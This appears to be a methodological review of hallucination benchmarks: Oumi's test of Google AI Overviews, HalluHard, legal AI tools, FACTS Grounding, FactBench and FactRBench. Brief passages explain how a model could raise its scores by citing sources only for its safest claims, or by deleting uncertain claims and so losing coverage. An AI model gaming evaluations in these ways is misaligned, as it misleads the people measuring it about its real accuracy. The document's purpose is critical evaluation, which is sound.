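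The share of overviews free of false claims could therefore be well below 91%. The share of correct answers that the links failed to confirm could also be below 56%, because in some of the overviews counted in that figure, the links may have confirmed the answer and only an aside was unsupported. Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, asked the Times: "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" The question is fair where the unsupported claim is the answer itself, but the published results do not separate those cases.

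Longer overviews could also explain the fall in support. If claims fail independently and each is as likely to be supported as before, an overview with 1.8 times as many claims would account for the entire drop from 63% to 44%. The share of claims supported in each round would settle this, but Oumi gives it only for Gemini 3, at 67%. Oumi also reports that the "rate of hallucination" rose between the rounds, but doesn't specify whether this rate is per claim or per overview.

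### Passages and whole pages

Oumi analyzed a query only if every citation in the overview pointed to a specific passage and the pipeline could find that passage. It compared the two models only on queries for which it had reliable overviews and citations in both rounds. Requiring specific passages kept the evidence close to what Google presented as its sources, but it excluded overviews that cited a PDF or a whole page, and those overviews may differ from the rest.

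The post does not give the number of queries left. News reports give 4,326, which is the size of SimpleQA, and 5,380 cited sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found an average of about eight sources per overview. At that rate, 5,380 sources would cover fewer than 700 overviews, although this estimate is too low if the Times counted repeated sources only once. Even with 700 overviews in each round, the rise from 37% to 56% would be nearly seven times its standard error (the typical size of a random difference), which is enough to rule out chance. The selection of queries is the more serious concern.

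Oumi also could not see what Google had given the model. It assumed that Gemini received the cited passages along with each page's title and address, but it acknowledges that Gemini may have used other text on those pages or sources that the overview did not list. Oumi defines a hallucination as a claim that the model's input does not support, so its test can't establish its statement that a third of claims are hallucinated. The test shows only that a third lacked support in the linked passages. That is still a problem for a reader who wants to check an overview, though a smaller one if the missing evidence is elsewhere on the same page.

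Xu and colleagues did check whole pages. In March and April 2026, soon after Oumi's second round, they ran 55,393 trending American searches, of which 7,583 produced an overview. They split the overviews into claims and had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compare 98,020 of the claims with the full text of the cited pages. The model labelled 11.0% unsupported, a third of Oumi's rate. Of all the claims checked, 7.0% did not appear in the pages, 2.7% contradicted them, and 1.4% had conflicting evidence across pages. Two human annotators reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98.

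Checking whole pages probably explains part of the gap, but the studies also differ in other ways. Trending searches are mostly about sport, entertainment and news, which many pages cover. Xu and colleagues also counted a claim as supported if the source only implied it. Their rate of unsupported claims may be too high, because they did not read cited pages on Facebook, YouTube and similar sites. If those pages supported every claim they could have supported, the rate would fall to 5.3%.

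The two studies agree much better on the share of overviews that are fully supported. Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% were, and the equivalent figure for Gemini 3 in Oumi's test is between 40% and 49%. This is odd because the studies' rates per claim are so far apart. Overviews in Xu's larger study averaged 13 claims. If a third of claims lacked support and failures were independent, only about one in 180 overviews of that length would be fully supported. Either Oumi's overviews were much shorter or the unsupported claims were concentrated in some of them. Unsupported claims would cluster in an overview that strayed far from its sources, but also in one whose cited passage was too short to cover what the overview took from the page.

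### The judge and its maker

A Google spokesperson also objected that the study "uses one AI to grade another" (Ortiz, 2026, *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*). Oumi replies that using language models as judges is accepted practice, including at Google, and says it estimated its judges' errors by hand. In a sample of 25 accurate overviews, the support checker made no false positives and about 3% false negatives.

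A hand check is the right response, but this one is small. Three per cent of 25 is less than one overview, so Oumi must have counted claims rather than overviews, and it does not say how many. Those error rates would give the checker a balanced accuracy of about 98.5%, averaging its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims. The original HallOumi scored 74.8% on a benchmark that Oumi designed. The new version may be far better, and claims in overviews may be easier to check than those in the benchmark, but 25 overviews are too few to establish an improvement of that size. Correcting the published rates for the checker's mistakes would also take a larger sample.

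Using the same judge in both rounds reduces the problem but does not remove it. If HallOumi++ wrongly rejected a fixed share of supported claims, longer overviews would fail more often for that reason alone. Oumi's post also names GPT-5 as the judge of correctness but refers to GPT-4 when describing the hand check. This is probably a slip, but if it isn't, Oumi checked a different model from the one it used.

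Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. Its post promotes the platform on which customers can build models like HallOumi, with free credits for new users, and a high rate of unsupported claims helps sell a product that detects them. This doesn't show that the result is wrong, but it is a reason to want outsiders to test the judge, which they cannot do while HallOumi++ is unreleased.

### Google's objections to the questions

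Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, told the Times that the study "has serious holes". Google argued that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for.

Wei and colleagues had another annotator answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty, mostly because a question was ambiguous or reputable sources disagreed. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) checked 1,218 of the questions for conflicting sources and removed 145, or 12%. The share in the full set is probably lower, because they had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and models are more likely to be marked wrong when the reference answer is faulty.

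A wrong reference answer can make a correct overview look incorrect, so the true accuracy may well be above 91%. Such errors are less likely to explain the rise from 85%, since both rounds used the same questions. They have even less bearing on the fall in support, because HallOumi++ compared overviews with the cited passages, and the reference answers affected only which overviews counted as correct.

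Google prefers an alternative, SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions that Haas and colleagues produced. They kept only one question per source document and removed near-duplicates (the original has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded). They also corrected answers where they could and set acceptable ranges for numbers. Oumi responds that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points, and asks whether it should have to test Google's product on Google's dataset.

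The scores are close, but this is a weaker defence than it appears, because changes to the test offset each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working without search, scored 55.1 on the original set and 55.6 on the new one. Removing disputed questions and setting new ranges for numerical answers had first raised its score from 54.0 to 58.4. Haas and colleagues then dropped questions that all the leading models could answer, to keep the test hard, and the score fell again. Faulty questions therefore had an effect of several points that can't be seen by comparing the totals.

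SimpleQA Verified would still be a poor replacement. Haas and colleagues recommend it only for models without search, because models with search score almost perfectly. Under its grading instructions, only the direct answer counts, so a response that gives the correct age but a wrong date of death could still pass.

Google's point about what people search for is stronger. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, called it "somewhat valid" in an interview with Ortiz, though he defended outside tests and Oumi's use of the ordinary search page. The mismatch between SimpleQA's questions and real searches matters most for the claim that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make 51 million of those answers wrong. But most searches don't produce an overview.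 If 13.7% did, as in the sample that Xu and colleagues collected, the total would be about 7 million, or fewer if everyday questions are easier than SimpleQA's. The comparison between rounds doesn't depend on this extrapolation.

### What changed between the rounds

The difference between the rounds cannot all be attributed to Gemini 3. Web pages changed during the four months between them, and Google may have changed how it chooses sources. Google may also have used different models for different questions, since the Times specifies only which model answered the most complex ones. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that the second round probably ran on Flash, a less capable version of Gemini 3. The results describe AI Overviews as people saw them in two particular months. Testing the models themselves would require giving both the same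 pages, which outsiders cannot do through Google's search page.

Google has published results from its own test in which Gemini 3, working alone, was wrong 28% of the time. The company says AI Overviews do better because they draw on search results. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* explains how the company selects links and checks that responses are accurate. But as the data scientist David Bader pointed out to Ortiz in July 2026, Google had disputed Oumi's study without publishing comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data of its own.

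Oumi does not appear to have published a third round, and the system it tested is no longer in use. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* that by November 2026 Google was using a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for the hardest AI Overview questions. Another round with the same questions could show whether support has recovered, and would be more informative if Oumi also published the number of claims per overview and the support rate per claim for all three models.

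## Web search as a grounding fix: the HalluHard test

AI Overviews used web search in both of Oumi's rounds, so that test could not isolate the effect of search. HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026, made a more direct comparison by running the same models on the same opening questions with and without web search. Search greatly reduced unsupported claims on research and medical questions, but it brought no improvement in two of the eight comparisons. Some of HalluHard's questions come from an earlier study of legal products whose makers had advertised search as a cure for hallucination.

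### Legal tools sold as free of hallucination

After several American lawyers filed briefs citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, the big legal publishers began selling chatbots that retrieve documents from the publisher's database before answering. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

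*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Journal of Empirical Legal Studies in 2025) tested three of these tools, and GPT-4 without search, on 202 questions. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they could not choose them after seeing which ones the tools failed.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Problems from bar exam courses; what a court held |
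| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether disability law in one federal circuit covers an employee's trouble commuting |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case |
| False premise | 22 | A question assuming that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels |

Magesh and colleagues scored correctness and groundedness separately. They marked an answer incorrect if it contained any false information, and checked the citations of correct answers. For example, an answer saying that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right. It is "misgrounded" if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and "ungrounded" if it cites nothing. They counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and classed refusals and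 correct answers without citations as incomplete.

The researchers did not score groundedness for incorrect answers, so the results don't show whether a tool's wrong answer accurately repeated an outdated source or was made up.

Lexis+ AI gave accurate, grounded answers to 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33%. Its answers were longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to hallucinate. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but 62% of its answers were incomplete. When incomplete answers are excluded, it hallucinated on nearly half of the rest, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

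All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, since the tools also differed from GPT-4 in their instructions and possibly in the underlying model. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the test, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

The tools did best on the false-premise questions. A generous scoring rule helped, because for these questions alone a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources. Still, Magesh and colleagues found few cases where a tool erred by agreeing with the user's mistake. In one failure, Lexis+ AI was asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, and linked to a real case by another judge, so the citation was "hallucination-free" only in the sense that the case existed.

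The researchers also compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the retrieved documents looked relevant. A better search engine would not have prevented one such error, in which Westlaw's tool credited a court with recognizing players' property rights in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing what the defendant company had announced.

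### HalluHard's conversations and citations

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, reused legal questions from this study and had a language model write 50 more. They chose question types that invite open-ended answers and left out the false-premise questions. The full benchmark has 950 seed questions, which each open a conversation: 250 on law, 250 on academic research, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Half the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30.

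Each conversation has three turns. After the model under test answers the seed question, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. It does the same after the second answer. Every question ends with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

For law, research and medicine, a program extracts the cited claims from each answer and samples five. The judge then checks each one for two kinds of failure:

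- A reference failure occurs when the cited source doesn't exist, or when the citation doesn't match it.
- A content-grounding failure occurs when the source does not fully support what the model attributes to it.

In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model wrote that SimpleQA, the set of short questions that Oumi used, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The model cited the right paper, so the reference was sound, but the content was wrong because SimpleQA's creators required answers that do not change over time.

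HalluHard's judge can search up to five times for a claim, and it downloads whole web pages and PDFs, whereas an older checker called SAFE relies on the short snippets in search results. A program then selects the passages most relevant to the claim, about 1,500 words in all, and GPT-5-mini judges the claim from those. If GPT-5-mini can't reach a verdict, a model with its own web search takes over.

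A claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails, so the published rate measures how often cited claims are unsupported. The extractor skips uncited claims, and the benchmark does not measure coverage. A model could therefore improve its score by citing sources only for its safest statements.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks the whole answer for invented packages, imports or functions, and a single one fails the answer. The programming figure is therefore the share of answers that fail, and the benchmark's overall average combines it with three rates of unsupported claims.

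### Why the questions had to be hard

Models had little room left to improve on easier benchmarks. With search, GPT-5-thinking answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and even a perfect search system might gain only another two points because some of the questions are faulty. On LongFact, which tests longer answers on well-documented topics, GPT-5 models hallucinated on only about 1% of claims without search.

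Obscure questions make differences easier to measure, but the resulting failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The rates measure how often models fail on difficult questions when they must cite a source for every claim.

Fan and colleagues examined what makes obscure subjects difficult, using 350 short questions about papers and artworks, some real but little known and others invented. Models declined questions about invented items more often than questions about obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that models have seen enough about an obscure paper in training to encourage a guess, but too little to answer correctly. The questions about invented items resemble false-premise prompts, so the results are consistent with the legal tools' fairly good performance on those prompts.

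### Results with search off and on

The researchers could compare results with and without web search for only two models. They left out Gemini's search because the judge could not open the links it returned, and the open models had no built-in search. To limit costs, they used 100 seed questions each for law, research and medicine, which gave up to 1,500 claims per model in each field. For programming, they used all 200 questions, which gave 600 answers per model.

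| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2-thinking, search off | Search on | Claude Opus 4.5, search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming (answers) | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* gives a hallucination rate of about 30% for both models with search. That fits Opus 4.5, but the rate for GPT-5.2-thinking is eight points higher. Both models date from late 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

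Fan and colleagues also report reference failures and content failures separately for research questions. Search cut reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

These categories overlap, because the judge's instructions automatically fail the content of any claim whose reference fails. Part of each fall in content failures is therefore the fall in reference failures counted again. Since a hallucinated claim has at least one kind of failure, subtracting the reference failures from the hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

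P(sound reference, unsupported content) = P(hallucinated) − P(reference failure)

| Out of 100 research claims | GPT-5.2-thinking, search off | Search on | Claude Opus 4.5, search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference failed | 28 | 6 | 39 | 7 |
| Reference sound, content unsupported | 47 | 46 | 45 | 23 |
| Both sound | 25 | 47 | 16 | 70 |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, almost the entire gain came from fewer bad references. The number of claims that misreported a real source barely changed, from 47 to 46 in 100, while Opus 4.5 also halved its number of such claims. With search on, when GPT-5.2-thinking gave a sound reference, the source still did not fully support the claim about half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for Opus 4.5.

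Opus 4.5's advantage may come from its choice of sources rather than from more careful reading. Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from a search link, so GPT may have been describing papers after seeing only their abstracts. Citing pages it can read is good practice for a model, but it doesn't show that the model can represent a difficult paper correctly.

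Some reference failures were also trivial. The judge rejected one citation because it gave the pages of a journal article as 637–644 when the article ends on page 645. A model working from memory is likely to make such slips, but with search it can copy the details. Correcting these slips is a real improvement, but it matters less to a reader than eliminating invented papers.

### Where search did not help

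With search on, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on legal cases rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and the share of failed programming answers from Opus 4.5 rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Neither rise is good evidence that search did harm, because each is only about 1.2 or 1.3 times its standard error, even if every claim or answer is treated as independent. Claims or answers from the same conversation probably are not independent.

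Another set of runs, which varied reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering), also suggests caution. Without search, GPT-5.2's legal rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. These differences are larger than the supposed effect of search and show no consistent direction. About two thirds of the rise in Opus 4.5's programming failures came from one language, Elixir, with 150 answers in each condition.

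Search did not produce the large improvement in law that it did in medicine, and Fan and colleagues don't explain why. The model may have found suitable cases and misread them, as Westlaw's tool often had. Bar exam problems may also depend more on applying a familiar rule than on finding a document. Separating the legal failures into reference failures and content failures, as was done for the research questions, would help to decide between these explanations.

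### Errors that carry into later turns

On legal, research and medical questions, hallucination rates generally rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, since a model's input includes all its earlier answers. On research questions without search, GPT-5.2 made 166 incorrect references in the first turn and repeated 34 of them (20%) later. Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%).

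Repetition is clearly part of the explanation, but at rates as low as 4% it may be a small part for some models. Follow-up questions about a case or paper may also be harder because the model that writes them has instructions to make them specific. In programming, however, hallucination rates fell in later turns, which the researchers attribute to requests narrowing from a whole program to a single function. To separate the two causes, a tester could ask the model the same follow-up question in a fresh conversation, or correct the false references in the history before asking it.

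The follow-ups also weaken the comparison between search on and search off. Each follow-up is based on the model's previous answer, so the two runs share a seed question but can have different second and third questions. If an answer written with search contains more detail, the follow-up may be about something more obscure, which makes the test harder for the system with search. A retest could reuse the follow-ups from one run in the other, although some would then refer to things that aren't in the new answer. Reporting first-turn results separately would avoid that problem.

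### Checking the judge

Two postgraduate students checked the judge by labelling about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took around ten hours. The judge matched their agreed labels on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, the latter slightly below the 92.5% rate at which the students agreed with each other. An OpenAI model with web search scored 84.9%, a difference from the judge of only about four claims out of 120.

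For the legal questions, another annotator reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% of them on references and 86% on content. The annotator was assessing verdicts the judge had already given, which may have encouraged agreement. Fan and colleagues report no similar checks for medicine or programming.

The judge made mistakes in both directions. It rejected a claim about a psychology book because the model had added sample questions for a physics class that were not in the book, even though the general advice was. It also accepted a detailed rule about puns in trademarks that the human annotator considered a generalization from one case about the name "Fish-Fri". The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to how literally each judge read a source.

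Errors of this size could easily hide or create a two-point change like the one on legal cases, but they could hardly produce the 54-point fall on research questions for Opus 4.5. The judge may also have been less reliable with search off, which is a more serious concern. It tended to reject vague citations that the students could identify, and a model that has just visited a page can give a full title and a working link. Some of the gain from search could come from citations that were easier to check. The human validation is too small to show whether this happened, and the results do not separate answers written with search from those written without it.

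### Search on ordinary prompts

All of HalluHard's questions require citations, but people often ask chatbots for things that need no search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,000 prompts from conversations donated by users. They let each model decide when to search, then ran the same prompts with search disabled. A language model scored the answers for factuality on a scale up to 5.

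On prompts where the models chose to search, web search raised the average score from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3-chat, from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok-4.3 and from 2.50 to 3.13 for DeepSeek-v4-flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29, although its answers became more complete. Sonnet searched on 825 of the prompts and GPT-5.3-chat on only 140, so Sonnet may have searched for many things it could already answer well. The fall is also small for such a rough measure, since human annotators came within one point of the judge's scores only 67% to 77% of the time.

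Amani and colleagues also checked the claims in answers written with search. At least 15% to 20% of the claims were not supported by any page the search returned or the answer cited. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% were supported only by pages that the model retrieved but never cited. Under HalluHard's rules, such a claim would count as a content-grounding failure if the model had cited the wrong page for it, and would be excluded if the model had cited nothing.

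## Scoring long answers: FACTS Grounding and FactBench

HalluHard's program checks only five cited claims from each answer, so it cannot measure how much an answer leaves out. FACTS Grounding and FactBench grade whole answers. FACTS Grounding supplies a document and fails any answer containing a claim the document does not support. FactBench splits an answer into claims, checks each one on the web and combines the results into a score. A model can do better on either test by writing less, so other researchers have added measures of coverage.

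### FACTS Grounding: one bad claim fails the answer

Google DeepMind released FACTS Grounding in December 2024. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which dates from December 2025 and is one of a set of four tests. The other three cover answers from memory, answers written with a search engine and answers about images.

FACTS Grounding has 1,719 prompts. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request and an instruction, usually to answer only from the document. In one prompt, a user who has seen window-washing robots online asks how they work and what they mean for the people who do that job. The prompt writers had to avoid questions about a text's tone or its author's intent. Such questions are the most likely to produce the unsupported interpretations that Hagar and colleagues found in the newsroom test, so a high score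 on FACTS Grounding is weak evidence that a model avoids that kind of error.

Scoring has three steps.

1. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each read the prompt and the answer. A judge passes the answer only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support.
2. The judges also decide whether the answer deals with the request. An answer that doesn't is "ineligible" and counts as inaccurate, even if all its claims have support.
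3. Each judge's score is the percentage of answers it passes, and the published score is the average of the two.

An answer that only one judge passes therefore counts as half a success. Cheng and colleagues use two judges because models tend to favour their own answers. In the first version, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, put that advantage at about 3% on average. They had three judges, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The current panel has no Anthropic model, so any remaining bias could work against Claude. (The two judges also agreed with human raters on only 72% to 76% of a set of test answers.)

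The table compares some of the December 2025 scores with the same models' scores for answering short questions from memory.

| Model | From a supplied document | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

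Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering from memory and 5 points lower when given a document, and both differences are too large to be chance. As with the AI Overviews upgrade, the newer model gave more correct answers but fewer fully supported ones. Gemini 3 Pro still came first on the leaderboard's headline figure, which does not show the drop because it averages all four tests.

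By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led the document test with 76.2%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, and newer models have come out since. The best score in the first version was higher, at 83.6%. The prompts are the same, but the judges and their instructions have changed. Because the two papers have no tested model in common, we can't tell from their results whether the difference comes from the models or the judges.

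### Short answers and the eligibility rule

This rule favors short answers, as does any answer failure rate. If 70% of a model's 20-claim answers pass and claims fail independently, cutting every answer to 10 claims would raise the pass rate to 84%.

The eligibility rule is meant to prevent this. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports this answer, but the answer is ineligible because it gives no reasons for the fall.

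In the first version, the rule lowered models' average scores by less than three points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The effect may have been small because the filter was lenient. An answer became ineligible only if all three judges rejected it. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 answers with human labels, and judging by the error rates, GPT-4o appears to have recognized only about 19% of the ineligible ones. If so, the panel could have recognized no more than that. Cheng and colleagues report no equivalent figures for the current judges.

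Even a perfect filter would pass an answer that addressed the request but left out most of what the reader needed. In the leaderboard's image test, human annotators list the essential facts for each question, and an accurate answer must include them as well as avoid contradictions. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.7% of answers against 58.8%) but covered the essential facts less often (59.9% against 67.7%). On the combined measure, GPT-5 scored 44.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.9%. FACTS Grounding has no list of essential facts, so it can't be used to make this comparison.

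### Splitting answers into claims: FActScore, SAFE and F1@K

A tester who splits an answer into claims can give partial credit. Sewon Min and colleagues popularized this approach in 2023 with FActScore, which they developed on biographies. A language model breaks each biography into short "atomic facts", and the score is the percentage of those facts that Wikipedia supports (precision).

In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies. Their LongFact has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and their checker, SAFE, looks for evidence with Google Search. They also introduced a score, F1@K, that takes the length of the answer into account. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones,

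P = S ÷ (S + N)

R = min(S ÷ K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The tester chooses K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall. An answer with fewer than K claims gets a lower R, even if all of them are right. But K is the same for every question. If K is 20, a complete answer to a question that needs only five facts gets a recall of 25%, while an answer with 20 of the 60 facts another question needs gets 100%.

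Splitting can also change what a claim means. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from model answers and found that about 13% were incomplete. Half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition. For example, one answer predicted what would happen to the price of gold if demand for jewellery disappeared, but SAFE left out the condition and extracted the claim that the price "could drop by 20-50% or more". When annotators restored the missing words in claims from a second set of answers, a quarter of the corrected claims changed label. Many went from supported to contradicted, so careless splitting can make a model look more accurate than it is.

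The paper's own method, VeriFact, adds a step that uses language models to find and repair incomplete claims. This step also checks for missing links between sentences, such as causal ones, because an answer can be right about two facts but wrong that one led to the other.

### FactBench and its third label

*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies claim-splitting to answers to questions that people have asked chatbots. Its checker, VERIFY, divides an answer into units and sets aside those that can't be checked, such as questions and disclaimers. It rewrites the remaining claims so that each makes sense alone, then searches Google in up to five rounds, refining the query each time. Finally, a language model labels each claim supported, unsupported or undecidable.

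VERIFY uses "unsupported" more narrowly than most tests of support. The label is for claims that the evidence shows to be wrong, which makes them contradicted claims. "Undecidable" covers claims that the evidence does not settle. The hallucination score combines the two:

H = (U + 0.5 × D) ÷ √V

U is the number of contradicted claims, D the number of undecidable ones and V the total number of checkable claims. Lower scores are better. An answer with 16 checkable claims, two contradicted and four undecidable, scores (2 + 2) ÷ 4 = 1.

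FactBench gives undecidable claims a weight of 0.5, chosen after two annotators checked 570 of them and found that 57% were true. A checker with only two labels would have had to either pass or fail all of these claims, whether true or false. The weight suits some models better than others, though. About 68% of GPT-4o's undecidable claims were true, compared with 51% for Llama 3.1 405B, so GPT-4o loses more marks for true claims.

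On the hardest prompts, VERIFY found support for 70.1% of the claims made by Llama 3.1 70B and 68.6% of those made by the much larger 405B model. The third label helps explain why the larger model scored lower. The 405B model had a smaller share of contradicted claims but a larger share of undecidable ones, a difference that two labels would hide. This was partly because it used more subjective language. For example, the 70B model described a book about the Debian operating system as a guidebook to the basics, which VERIFY marked as supported. The 405B model called the same book "a solid foundation" for understanding the basics, which VERIFY marked as undecidable. If a retest shows that a fix turned contradicted claims into undecidable ones, the fix may only have made the answers vaguer.

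The square root in the formula limits how much a long answer's correct claims can offset its errors. If an answer is four times as long and contains four times as many errors, its score doubles, whereas a plain proportion would leave it unchanged. A model can also lower its score by 29% just by writing half as much with the same share of errors.

### How FactBench chose 1,000 prompts

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues started with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, and narrowed it down in five steps.

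1. They kept the opening prompts in English and removed duplicates and anonymized text, which left 294,333.
2. A program grouped the prompts by topic and discarded the 48.5% that fitted no group, because these tended to be very specific requests.
3. A language model kept the prompts whose answers someone could check on the web, about 70,000 in all.
4. Two language models scored these for clarity, general interest and similar qualities, and about 4,200 passed.
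5. VERIFY scored the chatbots' answers, and the researchers kept the 1,000 prompts with the highest hallucination scores, after removing unsuitable ones by hand.

The final set covers 150 topics, from travel plans to graphics cards. The researchers label 532 of the prompts Hard because these came from conversations with the strongest models in the collection, such as GPT-4. Another 332 are Moderate and 136 are Easy.

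When testers choose the prompts that a model answered worst, the same model would probably score better on a second attempt, because some of those answers were bad by chance. For a fair "before" result, testers should therefore run the old system again rather than reuse the answers that they used to select the prompts.

Scores on FactBench also depend heavily on the checker. On the Hard prompts, the share of GPT-4o's claims rated as supported was 57% with FActScore, 67% with SAFE, 76% with VERIFY and 87% with Factcheck-GPT. The checkers split answers differently and look for evidence in different places, and Factcheck-GPT relies on its own model's knowledge when it finds none.

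### A fix that deletes half the claims

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure recall, or coverage. In an invented example, a reader asks for a full guide to using Wenlow Bridge, and a complete answer would contain 16 facts. The model's answer makes 20 claims. The evidence supports 16 of these claims, but they cover only 12 of the needed facts. The evidence contradicts two of the remaining claims and cannot settle the other two.

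The operator then adds a filter that deletes any claim the system has low confidence in. Ten claims remain. The evidence supports nine, which cover six of the needed facts, and contradicts the tenth.

| Measure | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported-claim rate | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% |
| FactBench hallucination score | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Grade if one bad claim fails the answer | Fail | Fail |
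| F1@K with K = 8 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| F1@K with K = 16 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Coverage of needed facts | 12 ÷ 16 = 75% | 6 ÷ 16 = 38% |
| F1 of precision and coverage | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The filter cuts the unsupported-claim rate and the hallucination score by about half, but it removes seven supported claims along with three unsupported ones and leaves the reader with half as many of the needed facts. The answer still fails under FACTS Grounding's rule because one unsupported claim remains. If the filter had removed that claim too, the answer would have passed with the same poor coverage, provided the judges thought it addressed the request.

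The shorter answer can have a higher or lower F1@K than the longer one, depending on K. When K is 8, the shorter answer still has enough supported claims for full recall, so its higher precision raises the score. When K is 16, the lost claims reduce its recall and lower the score. An operator who chose K after seeing the results could report whichever outcome looked better.

### Measuring what is missing: FactRBench

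Liu and colleagues built FactRBench, a benchmark that would expose this filter. It has a list of reference facts for each of its 1,096 prompts. They took 649 from FactBench, leaving out questions too open for any list to be complete, such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo. The other 447 come from Reddit forums where people answer questions about science, history, engineering and economics.

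For the FactBench prompts, four language models wrote answers, and every claim that passed a web check went on the list. For the Reddit prompts, the list comes from answers that readers had voted for. Besides precision, the benchmark reports recall:

recall = reference facts that the answer contains ÷ all reference facts

In the bridge example, precision would rise from 80% to 90% and recall would fall from 75% to 38%.

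A real answer from Llama 3.1 70B had the same fault. The question was why English was not the official language of the United States, given that official documents are in English. Its answer was that English was the country's main language in practice but had no official status at the federal level. This was correct until an executive order made English the official language in March 2025, and the answer's precision was 100%. Its recall was only 34% because the answer left out the reasons, which in the reference list included political resistance and worries about discrimination.

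Models with almost the same precision can differ in recall, which a test of precision alone would miss. GPT-4o had a precision of 83.3% and a recall of 52.4%, while Qwen2.5-32B had 82.8% and 44.1%. Part of GPT-4o's lead in recall is artificial, however, because it was one of the four models whose answers supplied the reference facts.

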